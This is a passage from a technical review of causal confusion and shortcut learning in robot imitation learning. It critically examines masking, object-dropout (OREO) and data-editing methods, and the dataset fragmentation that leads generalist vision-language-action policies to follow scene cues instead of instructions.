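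For an object absent from the demonstrations, GROOT outlines everything in view with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model. It then picks the outline whose DINOv2 features best match those of the training object. This let a policy trained on one mug handle other mugs. The method assumes that the scene contains only one object of each kind, because a second mug could also match. The confusion between brown and pink mugs that Devin and colleagues reported could therefore recur in the matching step.

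### Masks, boxes and appearance

GROOT keeps only the marked objects, while POCR removes the background but keeps every foreground object, including distractors. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Composing Pre-Trained Object-Centric Representations for Robotics From "What" and "Where" Foundation Models*, built it entirely from pretrained models and a short clustering step:

1. SAM outlines everything in the image.
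2. A clustering method, fitted to 50 images from the demonstrations, identifies the background, and POCR discards outlines that overlap it or one another.
3. POCR matches the remaining outlines to those in a reference image by comparing DINOv2 features, so that slot i normally holds the same object in every frame.
4. For each slot, POCR blacks out everything outside the outline and passes the result through a frozen encoder. This gives an appearance vector z_i, and the corners of the outline's bounding box give a position l_i.

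The policy combines the slots as

π = MLP( Σ_i SA[z_i, l_i] )

where SA is a self-attention layer, which lets the slots exchange information, and MLP is a small network. Blacking out the background before encoding keeps the cloth out of the cup's features, which cutting patches out of an already encoded image would not guarantee.

Across seven simulated tasks with 100 demonstrations each, POCR averaged 50% success with LIV, an encoder pretrained on videos of people. A policy that read LIV's global vector averaged 34%. Both figures use the best result each training run reached, which makes them somewhat optimistic. Shi and colleagues then changed the scene in three ways without retraining:

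| Task and change | POCR, before | POCR, after | LIV, before | LIV, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cup, two new food items | 79% | 76% | 49% | 27% |
| Real apple, new pear | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Real apple, new blue cloth | 70% | 50% | 40% | 0% |

Each real-robot figure comes from ten trials. The blue cloth was absent from the demonstrations, so it tests a shift in appearance. With the cloth, POCR succeeded five times and LIV never did, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03, Fisher's exact test). The difference with the pear could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.17), as could POCR's drop from seven successes to five.

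Removing the background also made the task easier to learn. Without the screening in step 2, success on the simulated cup task fell from 79% to 33% in familiar scenes, because the policy received many extra outlines from background patterns.

The screening protects less against a second object. A small cloth under the cup might count as foreground, and its box would then indicate the correct side just as well as the cup's box. A linear policy would rely on the cloth for half of its prediction, as it would with one slot per object. GROOT would exclude the cloth unless the demonstrator scribbled on it.

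### A baseline without positions

A comparison in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* seems to contradict POCR's results. Chapin and colleagues followed POCR in combining SAM masks with DINOv2 features, but the resulting policies failed to learn the tasks. They therefore left this baseline out of their tests with distractors, new textures and new lighting.

They gave the baseline each object's appearance but not its coordinates, which they say kept the comparison fair. They attribute the failure to the missing coordinates, masks that changed from frame to frame, and slow segmentation.

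The missing positions alone could do serious damage. In the two-spot task, a cup looks much the same on the left and on the right. If the policy receives only a description of the cup's appearance, it doesn't know which way to reach. Features computed from a whole image do contain some information about location, but Shi and colleagues found that it was not enough. They removed the bounding boxes from POCR and retrained the policies:

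| Encoder for appearance | Pick up cup: with boxes | Without boxes | Rubbish in bin: with boxes | Without boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | 79% | 64% | 35% | 25% |
| R3M | 78% | 55% | 33% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 71% | 23% | 30% | 10% |
| None | 56% | not applicable | 25% | not applicable |

The ImageNet version lost about two thirds of its success. On the cup task, boxes without appearance features did better than whole-image features from LIV, R3M or ImageNet. A system without boxes therefore lacks one of POCR's two main inputs, and its failure is weak evidence about POCR as designed.

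Withholding the coordinates was also not entirely fair to the segmentation baseline, which then had no explicit positions, while the slot-based policies received positions inside their slots. During DINOSAUR's training, the decoder must infer from each slot which patches that slot covers, so the loss rewards slots that encode where their objects are.

The other two explanations are plausible but untested. Slow segmentation is a problem on a moving robot. In POCR, running SAM took 1.5 seconds per step, which was tolerable only because the policy chose a few key positions per task instead of controlling the arm continuously. But a simulator normally waits for the next action, so delay is unlikely to explain the failure in Meta-World. Chapin and colleagues could have separated the causes by restoring the boxes and by using the simulator's exact masks. When Shi and colleagues tried exact masks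 in POCR, success rose by only about 3 percentage points on each of two tasks.

Because the baseline never reached the changed scenes, it also leaves open whether slots or segmentation masks make a policy more robust.

### Masked images since 2025

A simpler approach edits the camera image and leaves the encoder and policy as they are. Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)*, keep the gripper and the task's objects and replace everything else with a fixed background:

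Ĩ = S ⊙ I + (1 − S) ⊙ B

ARRO keeps the pixels showing selected objects and the gripper's fingers, and replaces the rest of the camera image with plain black or a coloured grid. A detector finds the objects from a written description, GPT-4o picks out the fingers from numbered regions, and a segmentation model tracks both. ARRO edits the demonstrations and the live images in the same way.

The choice of background mattered a great deal. The table shows how often policies trained on one robot arm succeeded at picking up a cube in simulation, using either the same arm or a different one. Each figure is based on 100 trials. Diffusion Policy learns from the demonstrations alone, while Octo and OpenVLA are large policies pretrained on many robots.

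| Policy | Arm | Original image | Black background | Grid background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Same | 95% | 15% | 100% |
| | Different | 0% | 12% | 99% |
| Octo | Same | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| | Different | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| OpenVLA | Same | 14% | 50% | 51% |
| | Different | 4% | 36% | 41% |

Diffusion Policy lost most of its success when the background was black, even with the same arm, and the grid restored it. Mirjalili and colleagues suggest that masking can discard useful visual cues. The table edge and other fixed features may help a policy judge where things are, even though they don't determine the right action alone. A grid provides landmarks that stay the same from scene to scene.

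By contrast, policies don't seem to need the robot's own appearance. *Shadow* (2025) replaced the robot's pixels with a plain silhouette during training and testing. Success rates did not change significantly on any task, with 100 trials per test in simulation and 25 on real hardware.

Mirjalili and colleagues ran tests on a real arm in which they changed the background, the table texture and the robot's appearance, and added irrelevant objects. Diffusion Policy did best with the grid on all four tasks, with ten trials each. In the cube-picking task, altering the scene reduced Octo's success rate from 50% to zero and OpenVLA's from 60% to zero. With the grid, both reached 40% in the altered scene.

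### When the mask is wrong

These methods shift much of the problem of unfamiliar scenes from the policy to the model that finds the objects. *PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025) tested ARRO on a WidowX arm with a new table, wall and objects, some in heavy clutter. ARRO did not raise the overall success of either policy tested. Its detector often chose the wrong objects in clutter and almost always missed the gripper.

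According to Zhang and colleagues, their version of ARRO differed from the original by also using the detector for the gripper. Mirjalili and colleagues had used GPT-4o for the gripper because standard detectors handle grippers badly, and had fitted their robot with brightly coloured fingers. The errors with objects in clutter are stronger evidence against the method than errors with the gripper, because the original ARRO relies on the same detector for complex objects.

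PEEK fine-tunes a vision-language model to predict which points in the image matter and what path the gripper should follow. It then blacks out the image except for small squares around those points and draws the path on top. Overall success on the WidowX arm rose 3.4-fold for ACT and 2.5-fold for π0, a large pretrained policy. Those gains combine the effects of the masks and the path. In a simulated cube-stacking task, success was 33.5% with neither, 52.8% with only the path, 65.6% with only the masks and 73.6% with both.

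PEEK's training labels are based on movement in the recorded videos, which ordinary behaviour cloning doesn't use as evidence of what matters. Software tracks a grid of points through each video and keeps those that move by at least 5% of the image's size, along with their final positions. When the arm lifts a cup off a cloth, the cup's points move but the cloth's don't, so the labels can separate the two objects even if they start together in every recording. However, the arm's shadow also moves, and a square around the cup can still show some of the cloth. Zhang and colleagues tested clutter and unfamiliar instructions, but not a cue that was paired with the target in the demonstrations.

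*TransMASK* (2026) uses no segmentation model and learns what to mask from the imitation loss. The objection to AFA's trained query also applies here, because masking a cloth that always predicts the action would not reduce the loss.

### Cues that survive a correct mask

Even a perfect mask leaves the selected object's own features visible. If every cup in the demonstrations was red and every bowl green, a policy that sees only the relevant object can still tell them apart by colour, and it may treat a green cup as a bowl. GROOT avoids this by discarding colour, but its policy then cannot follow instructions that depend on colour, and it could still rely on an incidental shape feature. Masks also leave lighting and reflections on the object unchanged, as Mirjalili and colleagues acknowledge.

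Relations between selected objects can also mislead a policy. Suppose the task is to put a mug on a coaster, and the coaster is 20 cm to the right of the mug in every demonstration. A policy could learn to find the coaster by measuring from the mug, even with the background removed. Neither object can be hidden permanently, because the task requires both. Only demonstrations that vary the distance would distinguish this strategy from finding the coaster directly.

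Masks can help create that variety for the background. *Augmentron* (2026) changes the surroundings in recorded demonstrations while leaving the robot and the task's objects unchanged. It outlines the robot by projecting a 3D model in the recorded pose into each camera image. SAM 3, a later version of SAM, outlines the task's objects and the work surface, so Augmentron can replace the surface separately from the rest of the background. The edited images keep their original actions, so a background that once predicted the action no longer does. Because the masks are used to edit the training data, the robot needs no segmentation model once deployed. But the task's objects keep their original colours and positions, so any misleading correlation among them remains.

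Varying the real scene may matter more than marking the objects in it. *SEVO* (2026) combined a segmentation overlay on the camera image with red lighting that made transparent objects easier to see. In its ablation, collecting demonstrations with varied backgrounds, lighting and distractors contributed more than either the overlay or the red lighting.

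## Hiding one object at a time during imitation learning

GROOT and ARRO show the policy only selected objects, so a person or another model has to select them. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues avoid this choice with OREO, a method that hides objects at random during training. If the policy relies on one object, that object will often be missing, which should push the policy to use the others as well. They tested OREO in Atari games and simulated driving, not on a robot arm.

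### Codes as objects

OREO finds its objects with a vector-quantised autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses an image into a grid of codes and reconstructs the image from them.

1. The VQ-VAE trains on the demonstration images, without the actions. Its encoder g turns an 84-by-84 image s into a grid of about 10 by 10 vectors, h_i.
2. The network replaces each h_i with the nearest of 512 trainable prototype vectors e_k. The number of that prototype, q(i) = argmin_k ‖h_i − e_k‖, is the code for position i.
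3. A decoder d reconstructs the image from the grid of prototypes, e.
4. A second encoder, f, starts with g's weights and then trains together with the policy.
5. For each training image, OREO draws a value m_k for every code, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Each position in the mask takes the value of its code: M_i = m_q(i).
6. The policy learns from the masked features, with the loss −log π(a | f(s) ⊙ M / (1 − p)).

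The VQ-VAE's own loss is

‖s − d(e)‖² + ‖sg[h] − e‖² + β ‖sg[e] − h‖²

where sg marks a quantity that the training step treats as constant. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second moves the prototypes towards the encoder's vectors, and the third keeps the vectors close to their prototypes.

With p = 0.5, OREO hides half the codes on average. It doubles the remaining features so that the average feature size matches that at test time, when nothing is hidden. Here is a hypothetical grid from the game Pong, where code 1 is the background, 2 a paddle, 3 the ball and 4 a number printed on the screen. OREO has randomly kept codes 1 and 3 and hidden 2 and 4.

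| Row | Codes | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 1 1 2 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Middle | 1 3 1 2 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Bottom | 4 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 |

Ordinary dropout deletes individual numbers from the feature vectors, so it almost never removes a whole paddle.

The codes group positions by appearance, so they correspond only roughly to objects. Pong's two paddles get the same or similar codes, so OREO may hide them together. An object with several colours may have several codes, which OREO drops separately. Masking can also leave information behind. With the layer sizes that Park and colleagues list, each position in f can draw on an area 70 pixels wide, which is most of the image, so when OREO hides the number's position, neighbouring positions may still contain information about the number.

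### The previous action on the screen

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games. The demonstrations were the last 20 or 50 games that a reinforcement learning agent played during its training. Each Atari game had a normal version and a confounded version, which showed the previous action as a number in the corner, as in de Haan and colleagues' study.

At test time, the number shows the policy's own last action instead of the expert's, so a policy that follows it tends to repeat its own mistakes. The policy saw each number in training, but the number can now appear in a situation that requires a different action. This is close to a correlation-breaking test, but not quite one, because the experimenters don't choose the number and the game score doesn't show whether the policy followed it.

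The policies also saw only one frame at a time. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so the number may have given them some useful information. When the policies saw four frames at a time on eight confounded games, OREO averaged 87% of human performance and plain behaviour cloning averaged 62%. Both did worse than with one frame (100% and 71%).

In a cleaner experiment, Park and colleagues trained one set of Pong policies on normal images, which show the scoreboard, and another on images with the scoreboard masked out. They then tested both sets with and without the scoreboard. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

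| Training images | Tested with scoreboard | Tested without scoreboard |
|---|---|---|
| With scoreboard | 3.1 | −15.6 |
| Without scoreboard | 15.9 | 16.6 |

Scores collapsed when the scoreboard was removed from policies trained with it. Scores barely changed when it was added for policies trained without it, so a change in that part of the screen isn't disruptive in itself. The test removes the cue instead of pairing it with the wrong action, but it still provides a useful baseline of about 16, the score of a policy that couldn't learn from the scoreboard.

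### Scores in 27 games

The table gives average scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. DropBlock, a form of region dropout, deletes 3-by-3 squares from the feature grid, and Cutout blanks out a square of the image. CCIL is de Haan and colleagues' causal-graph method, without the expert queries or trial games normally used to select the graph.

| Method | With number, 27 games | With number, without Boxing | Original, 27 games | Original, without Boxing |
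|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 73.2% | 58.9% | 82.0% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary dropout | 79.0% | 63.5% | 91.5% | 71.6% |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 65.8% | 99.0% | 73.5% |
| Cutout | 69.5% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 58.6% |
| Random shift | 88.1% | 56.5% | 91.7% | 62.5% |
| CCIL | 71.7% | 42.7% | 85.4% | 57.5% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 76.4% | 114.9% | 82.9% |

The averages without Boxing are recalculated from the published game scores. Boxing distorts the published averages because its human reference score, from an earlier study by Mnih and colleagues, is only 4.3 points. OREO's 36.4 points therefore count as 864%, and Boxing alone accounts for nearly half of OREO's lead over behaviour cloning when the number is on screen.

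OREO still has the highest average when Boxing is excluded, and it beat behaviour cloning in 25 of the 27 confounded games. But excluding Boxing, its lead over behaviour cloning is almost the same with the number present (17.5 percentage points) as with it absent (17.6). Adding the number lowered behaviour cloning's score by 6.4 points and OREO's by 6.5. If OREO worked mainly by stopping the policy from following the number, its score should have fallen less than behaviour cloning's.

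Park and colleagues interpret the gain in the original games as evidence that OREO also corrects confusion that occurs naturally, as with Pong's scoreboard. That may be true, but a method that simply improved imitation in general would produce the same pattern.

The CCIL result is weak evidence about causal graphs. The public code covered only a simple task without images, so Park and colleagues rebuilt the method for Atari. Its encoder needed an extra action-prediction loss before the policy could do better than chance. When CCIL used 100 episodes of play to choose its graph, it improved slightly but still scored below OREO in most of the six games tested.

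### Random shift without Boxing

Random shift raised the average from 73.2% to 88.1% when the number was present, but the whole gain came from Boxing, where the score rose from 18.8 to 38.3. Across the other 26 games, it did slightly worse than behaviour cloning, both with the number and without it. It beat behaviour cloning in 14 of the 27 confounded games and 10 of the 27 original ones.

In confounded Pong, random shift lowered the score from 3.2 to −0.1. In confounded Seaquest, it raised the score from 454 to 1,017, but it also raised the score in the original version from 528 to 948. Most of the gain in confounded Seaquest therefore can't come from weakening the planted cue. These results fit the earlier argument that a convolutional encoder can still detect a small cue after a shift.

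This is evidence that random shift doesn't fix causal confusion, at least when the cue is easy to read. It doesn't contradict the gains on robot arms, where random shift may help by making the policy better at locating objects.

### Simulated driving

Park and colleagues also trained policies on 150 demonstrations from CARLA, a driving simulator. They planted no cue and did not include random shift or CCIL. The table gives average success rates over four training runs, with 25 routes per task.

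| Task | Behaviour cloning | Ordinary dropout | DropBlock | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0% | 82.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Navigation | 16.9% | 30.4% | 21.7% | 35.7% |
| Navigation with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary dropout achieved between 58% and 72% of OREO's gain on each task. OREO's lead over dropout on the two navigation tasks was 4 to 5 points, no larger than the standard deviation between training runs. DropBlock, the closest competitor in Atari, did worse than ordinary dropout here, so neither is a reliable baseline for regularisation without objects.

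### Objects or stronger regularisation

DropBlock deletes squares regardless of what they contain, yet in the confounded games it achieved 57% of OREO's gain over behaviour cloning, or 39% if Boxing is excluded. In original Pong, behaviour cloning scored 3.7 in the main comparison, DropBlock 11.6 and OREO 12.5. Policies trained without the scoreboard scored 15.9, so DropBlock closed 65% of the gap between behaviour cloning and that score, and OREO closed 72%.

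OREO beat DropBlock in 21 of the 27 confounded games, so grouping by code may well help. But the two methods also used different drop rates: DropBlock's rose gradually to 0.3 during training, while OREO's stayed at 0.5. When Park and colleagues tried rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for OREO, higher rates gave better scores, so some of its lead may come from dropping more. Tuning the rate separately for each method would test this.

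Varying the number of codes tests grouping more directly. OREO would hide either the whole image or nothing if there were a single code, and would drop positions independently if every position had its own code. Park and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 512 codes and concluded that too few or too many could hurt performance. This mildly supports grouping, although their main results used 512, the largest of the three.

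In their slides on OREO, Park and colleagues attribute the gain to object-aware dropout rather than to the VQ-VAE itself. They base this on eight confounded games:

| Method | Encoder | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Trained with the policy | 70.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | Frozen VQ-VAE | 41.3% |
| Ordinary dropout | Frozen VQ-VAE | 45.7% |
| DropBlock | Frozen VQ-VAE | 53.0% |
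| OREO | Starts from VQ-VAE, trained with the policy | 100.1% |

The table shows that frozen VQ-VAE features make a poor input. It doesn't isolate the effect of hiding objects, because only OREO used an encoder that started from VQ-VAE weights and then kept training. The comparison needs a control that uses DropBlock with such an encoder. A stricter control would shuffle each image's codes among the grid positions before masking. Each mask would still hide the same number of positions, but they would no longer form objects.

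Park and colleagues also tested DropBottleneck, which removes features that don't help predict a target, in this case the expert's action. They expected it to fail because the number does help predict the action, so DropBottleneck would keep it. In confounded Pong, DropBottleneck raised the score from 3.2 to 8.2, compared with 14.2 for OREO, and it beat OREO in one of the four games tested. Encoders pretrained on actions could keep shortcuts for the same reason.

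### When the cup disappears

OREO hides the true cue as often as the false one. When it hides the cup but leaves the blue cloth visible, the policy can lower its loss only by relying on the cloth.

The earlier linear example shows the effect. Let α and β be the contributions of the cup and the cloth to the policy's output, and suppose the cloth is always under the cup in the demonstrations. With p = 0.5 and a correct output of 1, the policy outputs 2α + 2β, 2α, 2β or 0 with equal probability, depending on which objects are visible. The average squared error is smallest when α = β = 1/3.

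OREO's solution doesn't depend on how strongly the encoder represents either object. With the encoder that represented the cloth more strongly, OREO lowers the cloth's share of the prediction from 90% to 50%. With the encoder that represented the cup more strongly, it raises the cloth's share from 10% to 50%. In both cases, the policy's prediction leans towards neither object when the cup and cloth are on opposite sides.

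OREO can also add a shortcut that the demonstrations would otherwise rule out. If the cloth is on the wrong side in one demonstration in ten, an ordinary least-squares fit uses only the cup. With OREO's masks, the best fit is about 0.40u + 0.24v, where u is the cup's side and v is the cloth's, so the cloth gets 37% of the weight. When the cloth is on the wrong side, the policy still reaches for the cup, but its output favors the cup's side by a smaller margin.

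The problem grows with the number of misleading objects. If a cloth, a tray and a lamp are on the same side as the cup in every demonstration, the policy gives each of the four objects a quarter of the weight. It then goes to the wrong side when the cloth, tray and lamp are all on the opposite side from the cup. A cloth represented by three codes would have the same effect as three separate objects.

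Spreading attention evenly suits many Atari games, where most objects on screen matter, but only one or two of the objects on a robot's table may be relevant. Park and colleagues acknowledge that OREO doesn't identify causes, but argue that attending to all objects is a reasonable direction while finding causal variables in images remains an unsolved problem.

### A rerun with human players

*GABRIL* includes an independent test of OREO on 15 Atari games, using demonstrations from players whose gaze was tracked. Its own method adds a loss that trains the encoder's activity to match where the player looked. Another method in the comparison uses gaze to decide which features to drop. The table gives the average improvement over behaviour cloning.

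| Method | Original games | With previous action shown |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Gaze-guided dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |

OREO helped again, but it scored below behaviour cloning in three of the original games and four of the confounded ones. As in the first study, its advantage didn't grow when the planted cue was added, whereas the advantage of both gaze methods roughly doubled. Unlike OREO, the gaze methods use information from outside the recorded images and actions about which parts of the screen matter.

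The rerun also casts doubt on Park and colleagues' report that OREO scored zero, worse than random play, in every run of the original Demon Attack. OREO scored 1,080 in the rerun, well above behaviour cloning's 734, so the zero probably reflects a fault in the training or the table. *GABRIL* doesn't check the CARLA results, because OREO trained too slowly to be included in its driving test.

### Causal confusion on robot arms

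Park and colleagues suggest robot manipulation as a use for OREO, but it doesn't seem to have been tested there. One obstacle is the amount of data it needs. With five demonstrations per Atari game, OREO no longer outperformed DropBlock, which Park and colleagues attribute to unstable VQ-VAE training on so few images. Five Pong demonstrations contain about 10,000 frames, as many as 50 robot demonstrations of 200 frames each.

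*RECON* (2024) addresses causal confusion in robots differently, by having a person attach beacons to the objects that matter. A UR5 arm had to put toast on a plate with an irrelevant bowl nearby. After four demonstrations, the policy without beacons had linked its actions to the positions of both the toast and the bowl. It needed more than six demonstrations to perform about as well as the policy with beacons. Recording the extra demonstrations took at least 33 seconds, while placing the beacons took about 9 seconds.

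*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* places six irrelevant cubes in a simulated two-armed robot's training scenes to induce causal confusion. The cubes keep the same colours and positions in every demonstration, so they carry no information about which action comes next, and changing them tests how the policy handles a shift in appearance. The study compares its method with ACT, trained with and without randomised scenes, but not with OREO.

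## Shortcuts in generalist robot policies built on pretrained encoders

Most of the policies discussed so far learned one task or a few from recordings made in one place. A generalist policy learns many tasks from recordings that different laboratories made separately, and a written instruction specifies which task to do. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which add an action output to a network already trained on images and text. If large-scale pretraining were enough to prevent shortcuts, VLAs should not have any.

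Xing and colleagues found clear shortcuts in generalist policies. They tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a pool of more than a million robot recordings, using the same simulator as Dong and colleagues. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a Coke can. The spoon task comes from OXE's Bridge subset, and the Coke task occurs only in its RT-1 subset. The policies had apparently linked the look of the scene to the Coke task and ignored the instruction.

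The other failure involved π0 on a real arm, with a tissue bag and a snack bag on the table. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving the tissue bag, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving the snack bag, all filmed by the right camera. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. The policy successfully followed the instruction in only 20% of trials. Its average shortcut score was 0.6, where 1 means it clearly did the task paired with that camera in training.

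π0 is built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose image encoder is a version of SigLIP. In their simulated experiments, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights of the layers it adapts unchanged. They don't report whether the image encoder itself stayed frozen, so the failures can't be attributed to frozen features in particular.

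### Fragmented data

Xing and colleagues trace these shortcuts to the way laboratories build large robot datasets. Most of OXE's sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, filmed in a few scenes. Only 165 of its 182,158 tasks overlap between sub-datasets.

To measure visual variety, they passed the first image of each recording through DINOv2 and SigLIP and scaled the features to length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is

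1 / E[ exp(−t ‖x − x′‖²) ]

where x and x′ are the features of two randomly chosen images and t sets how close they must be to count as alike. OXE's sub-datasets scored far below ordinary image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, whose creators aimed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the sub-datasets formed separate clusters with little overlap, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation.

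Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and the task changed at the same times. In another, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, which creates clusters but no shortcut.

The clusters appear in the features of DINOv2 and SigLIP, so pretraining evidently leaves a recording's origin easy to identify. A policy can use that origin to narrow down the task.

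### How much the viewpoint reveals about the task

Here the task-relevant factor u is the instruction, and the irrelevant factor v is the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues consider two sub-datasets of equal size that share no values of u or v. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent.

1. Identifying the sub-dataset takes one bit, and identifying u within it takes H(u₁) or H(u₂) bits, where H is the entropy. So H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2, and the same holds for v.
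2. Knowing v reveals the sub-dataset but nothing more about u, so the mutual information I(u; v) is exactly one bit.
3. Dividing this by the average of H(u) and H(v) gives the normalised mutual information:

2I(u; v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. If each laboratory films one task from one viewpoint, C = 0 and the result is 1. If each films four equally common tasks from four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is two bits, so C = 8 and the result is 1/3.

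Xing and colleagues measure the spurious correlation with this quantity, but it doesn't always match how useful a shortcut is. The last column below gives the chance of guessing the task correctly from the viewpoint alone.

| Tasks per sub-dataset | Viewpoints per sub-dataset | C | Normalised mutual information | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1/3 | 25% |
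| 16 | 1 | 8 | 1/3 | 6% |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 1/3 | 100% |

Adding tasks makes the viewpoint a poor predictor of the action. Adding only viewpoints lowers the normalised figure just as much, but the viewpoint still identifies the task perfectly. Extra viewpoints might help by making the cue harder for a network to learn, but the formula doesn't account for that effect.

### A third object seen by both cameras

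If the sub-datasets share some values, Xing and colleagues derive an upper bound:

normalised mutual information ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

S adds up how often each sub-dataset's u and v take shared values. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap.

They tested the idea on the real arm by adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed by both cameras. If each camera's recordings divide equally between its original bag and the third object, C = 2 and S = 1, so the bound is 3/5. The exact value is then 0.4, down from 1 before the third object was added.

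With the new recordings, success under swapped cameras rose from 20% to 75%, and the shortcut score fell from 0.6 to zero. The tissue bag still appeared only in the left camera's recordings, so the original correlation remained. But the left camera now recorded two different tasks, so the policy had to use the instruction to tell them apart. A control with a different new object for each camera would show whether the improvement came from the overlap between cameras or only from the extra task per camera.

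The proof of the bound has a gap because it assumes that each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose two laboratories film the same two tasks from the same two viewpoints. One uses the first task 90% of the time and, independently, the first viewpoint 90% of the time, while the other uses each 10% of the time. The laboratories share every task and viewpoint, so the bound is zero, but the normalised mutual information is 0.32. Sharing tasks and viewpoints therefore isn't enough to remove the correlation if the laboratories use them in very different proportions.

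### Viewpoints and bowl positions in LIBERO

Xing and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in LIBERO. The robot always had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the ten tasks differed in where the bowl started and in the matching instruction. The demonstrations, 200 per task, were split into two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles. The test swapped these pairings to break the correlation between bowl position and camera angle.

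Xing and colleagues trained three policies. The first, Diffusion Policy, used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and received no instructions. The second, MiniVLA, is a smaller VLA with the same structure as OpenVLA, which combines DINOv2 and SigLIP encoders. They say they trained MiniVLA from scratch but don't specify whether its image encoders started from pretrained weights. The third, π0, was already pretrained on robot data.

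With the most fragmented data, all three policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded in the swapped scenes. Widening each range of angles, or moving the two ranges closer together, raised success above zero. Increasing the number of bowl positions per sub-dataset from one towards five, or mixing the two sets of positions across the table, also helped the policies that received instructions. The shortcut score fell before success began to rise, so the policies stopped following the viewpoint before they could do the correct task.

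More bowl positions did not reduce Diffusion Policy's shortcut, which Xing and colleagues attribute to its lack of instructions. Wider training ranges may have helped simply because they brought the training views closer to the test views, whose angles stayed fixed.

More variety can also make a shortcut worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success in the swapped scenes fell to zero. Each viewpoint now identified its task exactly, so the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task rose to 1, from 0.46 if the two original viewpoints covered five tasks each.

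The experiment can't show whether pretraining reduced the shortcut, because Xing and colleagues chose the camera angles separately for each policy to find the range in which its behaviour changed. They warn against comparing the policies' scores. π0 may have needed either less varied or more varied data than Diffusion Policy to avoid the shortcut.

### Editing the recordings

Laboratories can't easily refilm old datasets, so Xing and colleagues also tried editing them. For the two bags, they used an image generator to recreate each recording from the other camera's viewpoint. Success under swapped cameras rose from 20% to 55%, and the shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0.15.

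In principle, this editing removes the correlation, because every instruction now appears from both viewpoints. But the generated images may have visible flaws that could let a policy tell them from real ones. Since the real images from the left camera still showed only the tissue-bag task, such a policy could keep some of its shortcut.

Random crops can't produce the other camera's view, nor can they separate an object from its background. For that, Xing and colleagues swapped the objects themselves:

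1. A segmentation model cuts out the target objects from the first frame of every recording, to make a library.
2. For each image, it finds the object named in the instruction, and another model erases that object and fills in the background.
3. The program pastes a different object from the library into the same place, then puts the original object back elsewhere as a distractor.

They tested this on the banana and watermelon task described earlier, in which the fruit, camera and tablecloth always went together. The shortcut score on the real arm fell from 0.8 to 0.25. In simulation, they fine-tuned π0 on 242 recordings of the RT-1 and Bridge scenes, and the score fell from 1.0 to 0.68.

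### What the data experiments leave out

All these interventions change the data, not the encoder. They show that a pretrained encoder does not prevent shortcuts when the data strongly favour them. Pretraining may still help, but no experiment tested this by comparing pretrained and untrained encoders on the same recordings. Xing and colleagues list changes to the model as future work.

Their analysis of a linear model gives a reason to expect the encoder to affect shortcut learning. Early in training, the gradient for a factor grows with the distance between its values in the two sub-datasets. If the two viewpoints are three times as far apart in the encoder's features, the model relies on viewpoint about three times as much after the first training step. In OXE, the image features of different sub-datasets are farther apart than the instruction features, which could explain why policies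 follow the scene and ignore the instructions.

The encoder determines those distances. An encoder that places two views of the same table close together should weaken the shortcut, just as a faint cloth did in the cup-and-cloth example. The LIBERO experiment could test this by comparing several encoders with the same policy design and set of camera angles.

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tunes the policy by training its attention to match masks of the robot and the relevant objects. A separate module predicts these masks from the image and the instruction. The policy then runs without the module, so unlike ARRO, it doesn't need correct masks during deployment. The study reports better generalisation in changed environments but doesn't compare encoders.

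### Mixing real and generated video

Tong and colleagues also edit recordings, but focus on how much edited video to use. An image editor changes the first frame from one camera, for example to make the scene look like dusk. A video generator then applies that appearance to the remaining frames and the other cameras, using outlines from the original video to preserve the motion.

CIFT chooses the proportion of generated video before training the policy. It projects the image features onto the direction in which they vary most, then divides the absolute value of the projected values' mean by their standard deviation to get a feature score. The table compares this score with π0's errors in predicting recorded actions for folding clothes. The robustness score rises with lower error in changed scenes and falls with higher error in familiar ones.

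| Real : generated | Feature score | Error, changed scenes | Error, familiar scenes | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 0.142 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 | 0 |
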